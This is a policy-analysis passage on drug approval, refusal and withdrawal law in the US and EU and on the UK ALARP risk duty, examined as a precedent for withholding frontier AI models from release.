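# Refusing a medicine as a precedent for withholding a frontier AI model

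## What is being compared, and why does the comparison arise for AI?

A company needs approval from a regulator, such as the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before it can sell a new medicine, and the regulator can refuse. British workplace safety law instead lets whoever runs a hazardous activity continue, but requires them to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Each offers a precedent for AI developers and governments deciding whether to withhold a frontier model.

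If a company has trained a very capable model and serious risk remains after it has added every safeguard it can, does any established body of law forbid it to release the model? Medicine law offers a precedent, because regulators refuse drugs on roughly these grounds. The duty to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) also deals with risk that remains after precautions, but it mostly leads to outcomes other than prohibition.

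Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) write in *An FDA for AI?* that such systems usually cost a great deal to develop, are prone to misuse and carry risks for society as a whole. Withholding a model means training it but not releasing it to outside users. The developer's own staff may still use it. Not training a model at all is a separate and more drastic decision.

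### A refused drug and a guarded saw

In the early 1960s an American company wanted to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use abroad, under the brand name Kevadon. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer handling the application, refused to approve it. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), she found the safety data insufficient and the evidence more anecdotal than clinical. The company kept sending what it believed was proof. The FDA's profile of Kelsey recounts that about a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to clusters of severe birth defects, with hands and feet growing directly from the shoulders and hips. The lack of reliable safety evidence had been enough for Kelsey to refuse the drug before she knew that it caused birth defects.

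An employer whose joinery workshop has a circular saw must keep people away from the blade, normally with a fixed guard. But a fully enclosed blade cannot cut wood, so the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells employers in *Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 (PUWER)* to protect the blade as far as possible and use a safe system of work. Inspectors do not start by asking whether the workshop should be cutting wood.

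Legally, the guard rule is stricter than an ALARP duty, because *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* require fixed guards wherever "practicable", not just where "reasonably practicable". But both take the activity as given and concern how well the employer protects people while it goes on.

### The terms of each test

A company may not sell a medicine without a marketing authorization, which Americans call approval. A refusal is a regulator's decision not to grant an authorization that a company has applied for. If the company takes back its application before the decision, this is called a withdrawn application, and no refusal goes on record. Withdrawal of authorization, by contrast, means that the regulator removes a permission it has already granted.

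Regulators authorize a medicine for an indication, meaning a particular disease in a given group of patients, so they can approve a medicine for one disease and refuse it for another. For each indication, they assess the benefit-risk balance, which means judging whether the benefits the company has shown outweigh the risks. They can sometimes improve a doubtful balance by imposing risk-minimization measures, such as restricted prescribing, monitoring or a patient registry. These measures are medicine's closest equivalent to the safeguards a developer puts around a model.

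This arrangement is an approval gate, a rule that a product may not be released until an authority has judged evidence supplied by its maker. Carpenter and Ezell insist that such a gate is more than a veto. Many laws restrict entry to a market or require tests, but under what they call approval regulation, the regulator both requires the tests and decides based on the results. Each power reinforces the other, since a firm runs its trials to the regulator's specification because it can't sell the product without them. They note that most of the system's cost comes from those trials rather than the final decision.

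Under ALARP, the person or firm under the duty, called the duty-holder, must take every further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* contrasts this with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure goes ahead only if its benefits exceed its costs. ALARP presumes that the measure goes ahead, and the duty-holder can avoid taking it only by showing that its cost exceeds the safety gain by a wide margin. In HSE's two deliberately extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

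HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* puts the rule in arithmetical form. A duty-holder may leave a measure out if

cost of the measure ÷ benefit of the risk reduction > disproportion factor.

An ordinary cost-benefit test sets the factor at one. Under ALARP it is higher, and HSE believes it should rise with the size of the risk, although it has never published a formula. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) put the benchmark value of preventing one death at about £1 million. A hypothetical measure that costs £2 million and would prevent one death fails the ordinary test. Under ALARP the firm must still take it unless it can show that a cost of twice the benefit is grossly disproportionate, which would be hard to argue where the initial risk is high.

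British safety regulators also set an upper limit on the risk they will tolerate. They sort risks into three regions: broadly acceptable, tolerable only if as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and unacceptable. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes these regions, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (COMAH being the rules on major industrial accidents) traces the scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. Above the tolerability limit, where the unacceptable region begins, regulators treat an activity as unacceptable whatever its benefits, save in exceptional circumstances. This limit is part of HSE's framework for making decisions and is not implied by the words "reasonably practicable". In June 2025 HSE announced that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and republishing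 the tolerability framework, with no intention of changing the framework's principles.

### Four differences

The two tests differ in what they assess, which options they cover, who has to prove what, and whether the benefits of the medicine or model itself count.

| | Refusing a medicine | The ALARP duty |
|---|---|---|
| Object judged | A product, for a stated indication | The way a duty-holder runs an activity |
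| Options considered | Sale, sale with conditions, no sale | Further safety measures; "not at all" is normally outside the comparison |
| Who must prove what | The maker, before sale: that the product is safe enough and works | The duty-holder, if prosecuted: that doing more was not reasonably practicable |
| Are benefits weighed? | Yes, against the product's risks | Not those of the activity; the cost of a measure against the risk it removes |

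Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug regulation governs the molecule even more than the firm. ALARP applies to how an undertaking is conducted, so two workshops with identical saws can differ in legal standing if only one trains and supervises its staff. Releasing a frontier model resembles selling a product, but many of its risks depend on how the developer runs the service afterwards, so neither precedent is obviously the wrong one.

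The difference over options bears most directly on withholding. In medicine, not selling at all is the starting position. The company has no right to sell until the regulator grants one, so a refusal leaves things as they were. Under HSE's guidelines for its inspectors, an ALARP assessment starts from the present situation and compares each possible measure with it. For a new installation, it starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. HSE accepts that if a business could not achieve its "very essence or ethos" without a certain design, inspectors could not stop the undertaking by rejecting that design. They could only press for it to be made as safe as is reasonably practicable. HSE expects such cases to be rare, since most businesses can achieve their aims in several ways.

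HSE can still prevent further work on a design that falls short of ALARP. It disregards the duty-holder's ability to pay and the project's financial viability, so a required measure may end a project that cannot afford it. In its 2001 document, HSE also undertakes to consider banning an activity whose benefits cannot justify its risks. But such a ban would be the regulator's choice under its wider framework. Case law determines whether the duty alone can oblige anyone to give up an activity.

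Medicines licensing and workplace safety law both put the burden of proof on the firm, but they differ in what it must prove. A drug company has to make a positive case for its product before selling it. An employer normally needs no such permission, but if it is prosecuted, section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires it to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. In some high-hazard industries the firm must also submit a safety case, a documented argument that it has the risks under control, which HSE may reject. This is closer to the prior approval required for medicines, but the firm has to show only that its precautions are adequate, not that the enterprise is worthwhile.

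To a medicine regulator, "benefit" means what the drug does for patients. In the UK Health and Safety Executive's guidance on keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), it generally means the harm that a safety measure would avert. The value of the activity itself counts mostly indirectly, as when a new guard slows a machine and the lost output is added to the cost of the guard. A drug company has to show that a drug's benefits justify its side effects, but a furniture maker does not have to show that its furniture justifies the risk of injury to its workers. AI debates have tended to neglect the benefit side of the medicine test. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI policy has concentrated on safety and harm and done little to check whether the systems deliver what their makers claim, and without that evidence nobody can say whether the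 benefits outweigh the risks.

### How medicines came to need permission

In 1937 an American company could lawfully sell a new drug without testing whether it was poisonous. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes the mass poisoning that resulted. A salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which patients had safely taken as tablets and powder for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company laboratory checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance but did not test its toxicity, though a few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger. The firm sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide", and more than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with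 sore throats.

Officials and doctors recovered 234 gallons and 1 pint of the 240-gallon stock, but the FDA had a weak legal basis for seizing it. Selling a toxic drug was not illegal. The agency could seize the product only because "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and this one contained no alcohol. Ballentine points out that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to ensure its recovery.

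A bill to replace the old drug law had languished in Congress for five years before the deaths led Congress to pass it. The FDA's *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* explains that the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a manufacturer to prove to the agency that a drug was safe before selling it. This first check was weak, because the company could sell the drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days. The company also did not have to prove that the drug worked.

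Kelsey refused thalidomide under this law, which kept the drug off the American market. But unknown to the FDA, the company had already sent it to 1,200 doctors, some of whom were treating pregnant women. About 20,000 patients took it in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls an unregulated clinical trial. The FDA counts 17 births of deformed infants linked to the drug in the United States, compared with thousands abroad.

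Under the amendments that Congress passed in October 1962, a company could no longer sell a new drug by default. It needed the FDA's approval, and the agency had 180 days to decide. Manufacturers also had to prove effectiveness through adequate and well-controlled clinical studies. The FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* specifies that this evidence must relate to the indication for which the company markets the drug. The efficacy rule probably owes less to thalidomide, whose failing was one of safety, than to Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings, which began in 1959 with high prices and extravagant advertising. The thalidomide scandal then got his bill passed. The rule let regulators weigh a drug's risks against its benefits, whereas proof of safety alone had let them judge only the risks.

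Europe's first shared law on the subject had both elements. The Council of the European Economic Community's *Council Directive 65/65/EEC* (1965) barred the sale of any ready-made medicine in a member state without an authorization, and it made harmfulness and unproven efficacy grounds for refusal. The applicant had to substantiate the efficacy. The directive also required authorities to suspend or revoke an authorization if the medicine later proved harmful or ineffective. The present European code, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), descends from it.

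People working on AI policy took up drug regulation as a model because it already combines features that many reformers want. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) points to approval gates at which developers carry the burden of proof, and to regulators' long experience with novel products that could do severe harm. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked Congress in 2023 for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would balance the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. Carpenter and Ezell, who quote him, find that the debate has so far applied drug regulation to AI largely through vague metaphor.

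## On what legal grounds can a medicine be refused or taken off the market?

In both the European Union (EU) and the United States, an authority has to refuse a medicine if the company fails to prove its case. Once a medicine is on sale, the authority needs evidence of its own to remove it.

### The European grounds

The EU has two main routes to a marketing authorization. A company can apply to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for one authorization that covers every member state, and must do so for some medicines, such as biotechnology products and new cancer drugs. Otherwise it can apply to national authorities. *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) governs the central route, and the 2001 medicines directive governs the national one.

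On the central route, Article 12 of *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* requires refusal if the applicant has not "properly or sufficiently demonstrated" the medicine's quality, safety or efficacy. Quality means that the factory reliably makes the product described in the application. A good drug can be refused if its trials were too small or too badly run to show that it works. Incorrect documents, or a label or package leaflet that breaks the rules, are also grounds for refusal. A refusal prohibits sale throughout the Union, and the reasons must be published.

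The prohibition has exceptions. Member states may let a doctor order an unauthorized medicine for an individual patient, on the doctor's own responsibility. They may also permit temporary distribution of an unauthorized medicine when an infection is spreading or after a chemical or nuclear release. Both exceptions remain in the Council of the European Union's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), the final compromise text of a law to replace the 2001 directive.

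For national authorizations, Article 26 of the 2001 directive gives three main grounds for refusal: an unfavorable benefit-risk balance, efficacy insufficiently substantiated by the applicant, and a composition that differs from the one declared. Because unproven efficacy is a separate ground, a harmless pill with no demonstrated effect is refused. Article 12, which covers the central route, does not mention the benefit-risk balance, but EMA's experts apply it there too. The Council of the European Union calls it a fundamental principle that only medicines with a positive balance are authorized.

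Article 116 of the directive covers medicines already on sale. Authorities must suspend, revoke or vary an authorization if they conclude that the medicine is harmful, lacks therapeutic efficacy, has an unfavorable balance of benefits and risks, or differs from its declared composition. They may also act when the supporting documents are incorrect or the company has not met a condition of its authorization. For centrally authorized medicines, the European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the decision on EMA's advice.

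The two articles treat efficacy differently. An authority can refuse a medicine if the applicant has not substantiated its efficacy. To take a medicine off the market for lack of efficacy, the authority must conclude that patients cannot obtain therapeutic results from it, which is how the directive defines the term. Both articles also list an unfavorable balance of risks and benefits as a ground, so an authority that doubts the efficacy of a medicine already on sale can still act if the known risks now outweigh the remaining benefit.

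### The American grounds

Section 355 of title 21 of the United States Code contains the American approval system for drugs, which Congress created in 1938 and tightened in 1962. Under subsection (d), the FDA must refuse an application if the company did not test the drug's safety by all reasonably applicable methods. It must also refuse if the results show that the drug is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe, or if the FDA has too little information to tell whether it is safe.

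The agency must also refuse a medicine if the company does not supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, the statute's term for well-controlled studies. Since 1997 the agency has been able to accept one such study together with confirmatory evidence. The remaining grounds are inadequate manufacturing controls, misleading labeling and missing patent information.

Subsection (d) does not list an unfavorable balance of benefits and risks as a ground for refusal, but the FDA interprets "safe" to mean that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks in the labeled use. It does so because almost all effective drugs have side effects. The Supreme Court read the word similarly in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), a case about Laetrile, an unproven cancer remedy. It held that the safety requirement also protects terminally ill patients, and that a drug is unsafe if the prospect of therapeutic benefit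 does not offset its potential to injure or kill.

Subsection (e) requires the FDA to withdraw an approval if experience or scientific data show that the drug is unsafe, or if new evidence, taken together with the old, means that the drug is no longer shown to be safe. The FDA must also withdraw approval if it finds, on the basis of new information, that there is no longer substantial evidence of effectiveness, or if the application contains an untrue statement of a material fact. In each case the company is entitled to notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it loses its approval.

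That protection could leave a dangerous drug on sale for years, so the subsection contains an emergency power. If the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds an "imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary may suspend the approval at once and offer an expedited hearing afterwards. Congress barred the Secretary from delegating this power, even to the FDA, and Secretaries have rarely used it. The best-known case was in 1977, when Secretary Joseph Califano suspended approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

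### How the EU reaches a refusal

An application on the central route goes to EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use. EU countries nominate the committee's members, two of whom, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, lead the assessment. The EU regulation gives the committee 210 days from receiving a valid application to deliver its opinion. At least 80 of those days are for analyzing the scientific data, unless the rapporteurs finish early.

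The clock stops whenever the committee asks the company for more information. In practice, the committee sends a long list of questions around day 120 and a shorter list of outstanding issues around day 180, so an application usually takes well over 210 calendar days. The committee may have an official laboratory test the product and may order a factory inspection, which can be unannounced.

If the committee's opinion is negative, the company has 15 days to ask for a re-examination and 60 days from receiving the opinion to explain its grounds. The committee then has 60 days to re-examine the opinion under a new rapporteur. It may consider only the points the company has raised and the data it already had, so a company that has since finished another trial must submit a new application to have the results considered.

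Legally, the committee only gives advice, and the Commission decides. After receiving the final opinion, the Commission has 15 days to prepare a draft decision, and it must explain in detail any departure from the advice. Member states normally get 22 days to comment. If their comments raise important new scientific questions, the application goes back to EMA. Otherwise, the Commission makes its final decision within 15 days of hearing from a standing committee of member-state representatives.

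The company can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months. The judges check whether the authorities followed the procedure, gave adequate reasons and avoided manifest errors, but they do not repeat the scientific assessment. If the company wins, the Commission makes a new decision rather than the court authorizing the medicine. Companies challenge refusals by national authorities in the national courts.

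### How the United States reaches a refusal

In the United States, the FDA both assesses the evidence and makes the decision. It has 60 days to determine whether an application is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six. Its reviewers send the company questions during this time and may consult an advisory committee of outside experts, whose vote does not bind the agency.

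If the FDA is not satisfied with an application, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies it found and, where possible, what the company could do about them. The drug cannot go on sale. The company may correct the deficiencies and resubmit, and the FDA then aims to respond within two or six months, depending on how much is new. The company may instead withdraw the application or ask for a hearing. If the company does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn.

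The letter is not formally the refusal order described in subsection (d), because the FDA can issue that order only after offering a hearing. Most companies never get that far, because they have more to gain from running another trial or correcting their manufacturing process than from suing an agency that will also judge their next application. In effect, most American refusals let the company try again, and a firm can spend years between a first letter and an approval without ever receiving a final refusal.

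The FDA's commissioner can deny a company's request for a hearing if the company's evidence raises no genuine and substantial issue of fact, and then issue the order refusing the medicine. The company can challenge the order in a federal court of appeals, which accepts the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

Vanda Pharmaceuticals, the maker of the sleep drug Hetlioz, took its challenge to an FDA refusal to court. The FDA sent it a complete response letter in 2019 on its application to sell the drug for jet lag, and later refused both the application and a hearing. In August 2025 the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit set that order aside because the FDA had not properly dealt with the company's expert evidence. The case went back to the agency, and six years after the letter Vanda still had no approval for jet lag.

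### Who has to prove what after authorization

Before a medicine is authorized, doubt about it counts against the company. After authorization, the company has a right to sell the medicine, and the authority must give reasons for withdrawing that right. The main European case on how strong those reasons must be is *Artegodan v Commission*, which concerned a group of appetite suppressants related to amphetamine.

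In 1996 the Commission reviewed these drugs and left them on the market under tighter conditions of use. In March 2000 it ordered member states to withdraw the drugs' authorizations. In the meantime, the experts' standard of efficacy had changed. They had come to think that a treatment for obesity should produce lasting weight loss, which short courses of these drugs could not do. The drugs had not become more dangerous, and no new trial had shown that they failed. Artegodan, a German company that sold one of them, sued along with other manufacturers.

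The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, annulled the decisions in November 2002 (case T-74/00 and others), mainly because the Commission had no power to order the withdrawal of these national authorizations. It also held that the withdrawals would have been unlawful even if the Commission had had that power, and this part of the judgment deals with doubt.

Under the precautionary principle, which gives public health precedence over economic interests, the court held that an authority may act without proof of harm while the science is still uncertain. The authority needs "solid and convincing evidence" that can reasonably raise doubts about the medicine's safety or efficacy, even if it does not settle the matter. But the doubts must come from new data or information. The Commission had only applied a new criterion to the evidence available in 1996, and the court held that this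 was not enough.

The Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in July 2003 (case C-39/03 P). It agreed that the Commission had lacked the power to act and, because that was enough to decide the case, did not examine the rest. The annulment is therefore final, but the Court of Justice neither endorsed nor reversed the lower court's passage on doubt. That passage is useful authority, though a later court could depart from it more easily than from a ruling of the Court of Justice. Artegodan later claimed damages and lost at both levels.

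American courts have set a similar threshold. In *Rhone-Poulenc v. FDA* (1980), the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the withdrawal of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that farmers used to fatten cattle and sheep and that can cause cancer. Under the animal-drug provision, which closely resembles subsection (e), the FDA first had to produce new evidence that raised a serious question about safety. The manufacturers then had to prove the drug safe, which they could not do.

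When an authority wants to withdraw a medicine, only part of the burden of proof shifts to it. It has to start the proceedings and needs something new to base them on, but neither judgment requires it to prove that the medicine does more harm than good. The delay and cost of the proceedings matter more. The medicine normally stays on sale until they end, whereas a new medicine stays off the market while its application is reviewed. A licensing law for AI on this pattern would give developers of unreleased models much more reason to produce evidence quickly than developers of released ones.

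### Conditional and accelerated approval

Both systems let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases on weaker evidence if they agree to supply the missing evidence later. In the EU, Article 14-a of the regulation allows a conditional authorization before the clinical data are comprehensive. The benefit of having the medicine immediately must outweigh the risk of the missing data, and the company must complete specified studies. The authorization must be renewed every year.

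Accelerated approval in the United States relaxes the requirement for what kind of effect a company must show. The FDA can accept an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. It can also accept a clinical result that comes earlier than the outcome of interest. The company must then normally run a confirmatory trial to test whether the predicted benefit is real.

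Makena, a weekly hormone injection, was meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In the trial that supported the application, 37 percent of treated women gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those on placebo. The trial had not established that the treatment made babies healthier, although fewer early births should have that effect. In February 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval and required a confirmatory trial.

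That trial, PROLONG, enrolled about 1,700 women and reported in March 2019. The drug had no detectable effect on either of the trial's main outcomes. Births before 35 weeks occurred in 11.0 percent of the treated group and 11.5 percent of the placebo group, a difference easily explained by chance. Serious complications or death affected about 5 percent of the newborns in both groups.

The FDA's advisers were split at first, voting nine to seven in October 2019 to pursue withdrawal. A year later the agency's drug center formally proposed it. The manufacturer asked for a hearing and argued that most women in PROLONG were at lower risk, many of them in Russia and Ukraine, and that Makena might still help higher-risk American women like those in the first trial. The drug center replied that it could find no group of patients in whom the data showed a benefit.

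At the hearing in October 2022, the advisers this time voted fourteen to one against keeping the drug on the market. The company then offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily after a period for selling off stock. The FDA rejected that timetable and withdrew the approval in April 2023, effective immediately. This was four years after the trial result and two and a half years after the formal proposal. Throughout those four years, women could still receive injections whose side effects included blood clots and depression, even though the best available trial had not shown a benefit.

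Makena's withdrawal was delayed by the procedure, not by a lack of legal grounds. Nobody disputed that the FDA could withdraw a drug whose confirmatory trial had failed. Congress changed the procedure in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. To withdraw an accelerated approval, it must give notice, invite comments and offer the company a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, but it no longer has to hold the kind of hearing that Makena's maker received.

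In Europe, a conditional authorization expires after one year unless the Commission renews it, so the company regularly has to defend its product again. Removing a drug can still be slow. Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, received a conditional authorization in 2014. EMA's committee first recommended against renewal in September 2023, after a further trial had failed to confirm the benefit. The company requested a re-examination, the Commission sent the file back for another review, and the authorization ended only in March 2025. Patients' families still thought this was too soon, because they had no comparable alternative.

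### The EU reform and environmental risk

The EU has adopted replacements for both of its main medicines laws. The Council adopted its positions on 28 September 2026, and the European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November (Loyens & Loeff, *EU Pharma Package Approved*, 2026). EMA (2026) welcomed the publication of the new laws on 3 December. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European research network for children's medicines, the two acts are Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 and Directive (EU) 2026/2649. They enter into force on 23 December 2026, and most provisions apply from December 2028.

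Much of the reform concerns shortages, innovation and the protection of companies' data. It will also shorten EMA's assessment period from 210 to 180 days, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026). The most interesting change to the grounds of refusal concerns the environment.

Under the 2001 directive, a company has to assess the environmental risks of its medicine, such as residues that pass through patients into rivers. But the directive leaves those risks out of the benefit-risk balance, which includes only risks to patients and public health. When the EU amended the directive in 2004, it stated in the preamble that environmental impact should not be a criterion for refusal. Authorities can only ask for precautions, such as disposal instructions on the package.

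The Commission's 2023 proposal reversed this. It required refusal if the environmental assessment was incomplete or poorly substantiated, or if the applicant had not sufficiently addressed the risks identified in it. In the compromise text of February 2026, the Council of the European Union made environmental risk a general standard for medicines on both routes, alongside quality, safety and efficacy. The preamble still describes the underlying principle as a positive benefit-risk balance after an assessment of quality, safety and efficacy.

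If the adopted articles keep the ground that the Commission proposed, environmental risk will be assessed separately instead of being weighed against the medicine's benefits. Regulators would ask whether the company had investigated the risk properly and done enough about it, without having to decide how much river pollution a cancer drug justifies. This is closer to the ALARP duty than to the usual test for medicines. A company could fail for neglecting the risk, but there would be no limit on the harm that remains after adequate precautions.

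The new duties also cover risks beyond those to the patient. For antimicrobial drugs, according to Mondaq's *Getting ready for the EU Pharma Package Part 2*, the assessment must cover the risk that manufacturing, use or disposal will produce resistant microbes in the environment, including at factories outside the EU. After authorization, the company must update its assessment without undue delay if new information could change the conclusions. The harm from such resistance falls largely on people who never took the medicine and have no say in whether others do. Many of the harms feared from frontier models would also fall on people who don't use them, and regulators have so far had little experience of refusing a medicine to protect such people.

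That experience will not come quickly. Some parts of the package apply sooner, but Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) notes that the general application date is 24 months after entry into force and that existing rules continue until then. Until December 2028, an applicant with an effective and acceptably safe drug should not expect a refusal because of the drug's environmental effects.

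## How do regulators judge whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks?

The FDA and EMA both set out a medicine's benefits and harms in a standard format, then decide by judgment whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Statisticians and economists have proposed formulas for this last step. Regulators have tried some of them, but neither agency decides by formula.

The standard formats for weighing a medicine's benefits against its risks are fairly new. In 1998 the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences called it frustrating that nobody had a tested way to combine benefit and risk data into a single measure. An EMA working group later noted that none of the main regulators, in the EU, the United States or Japan, had issued a list of benefit and risk criteria.

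### The FDA's framework

In 2012 Congress required the FDA to adopt a structured framework for weighing benefits and risks, but left the criteria for approval unchanged. According to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), reviewers fill in a table with one row each for the condition, the current treatment options, the benefit, and the risk and its management. They enter the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another, then write a summary that brings the rows together.

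Suppose a company applies to sell a new blood thinner for people with an irregular heartbeat, which can cause clots that travel to the brain. In the row for the condition, reviewers would record how often these patients have strokes and how badly the strokes disable them. In the row for current treatments, they would describe how well existing blood thinners work and which patients cannot take them. The benefit row would show how many strokes the drug prevented in trials, and the risk row would show how many serious bleeds it caused and whether monitoring could prevent some of them.

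The first two rows affect how much risk the agency will accept. It tolerates more risk when patients have no other treatment, and less when safer treatments exist or when the drug is preventive and the people taking it may be healthy.

Regulators can still approve a drug with serious risks. The company might show that the drug improves survival in a deadly disease, or that it helps patients who do not respond to existing drugs. A lower dose might keep most of the benefit with less harm. The FDA also counts it in a drug's favor if patients can tell early whether it is working, because those it doesn't help can stop taking it.

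### EMA's effects table

EMA uses a more compact format, an effects table in which each row covers one important effect of the drug, favorable or unfavorable. The columns give a description of the effect, its unit of measurement, the results in the treated and control groups, and the strength of the evidence. EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014) illustrates the format with vandetanib, a drug for a rare thyroid cancer.

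The agency began a pilot in September 2013 that aimed to include at least ten applications for new active substances. The rapporteur and co-rapporteur each prepared a table for their first assessment reports, at day 80, and updated it until day 210. The table later became part of the committee's assessment template, according to Kouroumalis's *Benefit/risk assessment of medicinal products* (2019), a summer-school talk in which an EMA official gave his personal views.

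Neither format provides a rule for weighing benefits against harms. Reviewers can see the strokes and the bleeds side by side, but they still have to decide how many bleeds one prevented stroke is worth. The effects may also differ in how long they last and how certain they are. The FDA accepts that its assessment "inevitably involves a qualitative, subjective judgment". The framework adds a record of the reasons, so that a company or an outside critic can see where they disagree with the agency.

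### Putting numbers on the balance

The main quantitative alternative is multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a method for comparing options that differ in several respects. Assessors choose the effects that matter, estimate how often each occurs with and without the drug, and give each a weight for its importance. They then add up the results and vary the weights to see whether the verdict changes. In its simplest form the calculation is

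B = Σ wᵢbᵢ − Σ vⱼhⱼ

B is the overall balance, which is positive when the benefits outweigh the harms. For each benefit i, bᵢ is the number of additional patients per 1,000 who gain that benefit because of the drug, and wᵢ is the weight of one such case. For each harm j, hⱼ is the number of additional patients per 1,000 who suffer it, and vⱼ is the weight of one such case. Σ means the sum over all the benefits or all the harms. All the weights must be on the same scale.

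Suppose the hypothetical blood thinner prevents 10 strokes and causes 15 major bleeds for every 1,000 patients who take it for a year. The assessors give a stroke a weight of 1. If they judge a bleed to be half as bad, the balance is 10 − (0.5 × 15) = +2.5 and the drug passes, but if they judge it to be 0.8 times as bad, the balance is −2 and the drug fails.

| Use of the drug | Prevented per 1,000 patients | Major bleeds per 1,000 patients | Weight of a bleed | Balance |
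|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients with the irregular heartbeat | 10 strokes (weight 1) | 15 | 0.5 | +2.5 |
| The same patients, bleeds judged worse | 10 strokes (weight 1) | 15 | 0.8 | −2 |
| A milder disease | 10 leg clots (weight 0.3) | 15 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Only patients who have already had a stroke | 20 strokes (weight 1) | 15 | 0.8 | +8 |

The third row shows the effect of severity. The drug works as often and causes as many bleeds as before, but it now prevents leg clots, which the assessors consider much less serious than strokes. The side effects that were acceptable for preventing strokes now outweigh the drug's benefit.

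A regulator can still approve the drug for a narrower indication. Suppose that 400 of the original 1,000 patients have already had a stroke, and that they account for 8 of the 10 strokes prevented but only 6 of the 15 bleeds. If the regulator authorizes the drug only for them, the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, even with the higher weight for bleeds. The other 600 patients have 9 bleeds for 2 strokes prevented, so the drug does them more harm than good at either weight. The first row doesn't show this loss because the benefit to patients with a previous stroke is larger.

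Assessors can use the calculation to see how closely they need to agree. In the example, the verdict for all patients changes when a bleed counts for two-thirds of a stroke. Experts who disagree about the exact weight can still reach the same decision if their weights are all above or all below that figure. But the result also depends on which effects they include, and they can count a harm twice by listing both the bleed and the hospital stay that follows it.

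European regulators have tested the method on real applications. EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2011) describes tests at the national agencies of France, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Spain. Each agency chose a drug that EMA's committee was then reviewing, and four to six of the agency's staff built a model of the drug and its comparators in a one-day workshop. According to EMA's *Regulatory and methodological standards to improve benefit-risk evaluation of medicines* (2014), EMA hoped that such models would make assessments more consistent and easier to audit. But for routine use it adopted the effects table, which has no weights.

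The FDA lets companies submit quantitative analyses of benefits and risks, and thinks they can help when the trade-offs are complex. It does not prescribe a method, and it considers a qualitative assessment adequate in many cases. A quantitative analysis may inform the FDA's decision but does not determine it.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a drug that does not work (a type I error) or refuse one that does (a type II error). For a trial of a given size, a stricter standard of proof makes type I errors less likely and type II errors more likely. A regulator could avoid all type I errors by refusing every drug, including those that work.

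By convention, a company sets its trial's statistical threshold at 2.5 percent, so that a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing. The company recruits enough patients to give a drug with the hoped-for effect a good chance of passing, often 80 percent. These numbers are usually the same for a cancer drug and a sleeping pill.

An alternative is to estimate how harmful each error would be and choose the threshold that minimises the expected total harm. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (Grieve, 2024) applies this method to a trial for restless legs syndrome with 64 patients in each group. The conventional design accepts a 2.5 percent chance of passing a useless drug and about a 20 percent chance of failing a good one. If the first error is three times as harmful as the second, the best combination is 3.6 percent and about 15 percent. So even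 someone who worries much more about bad approvals should accept a slightly higher chance of one in this trial.

### How strict should the threshold be?

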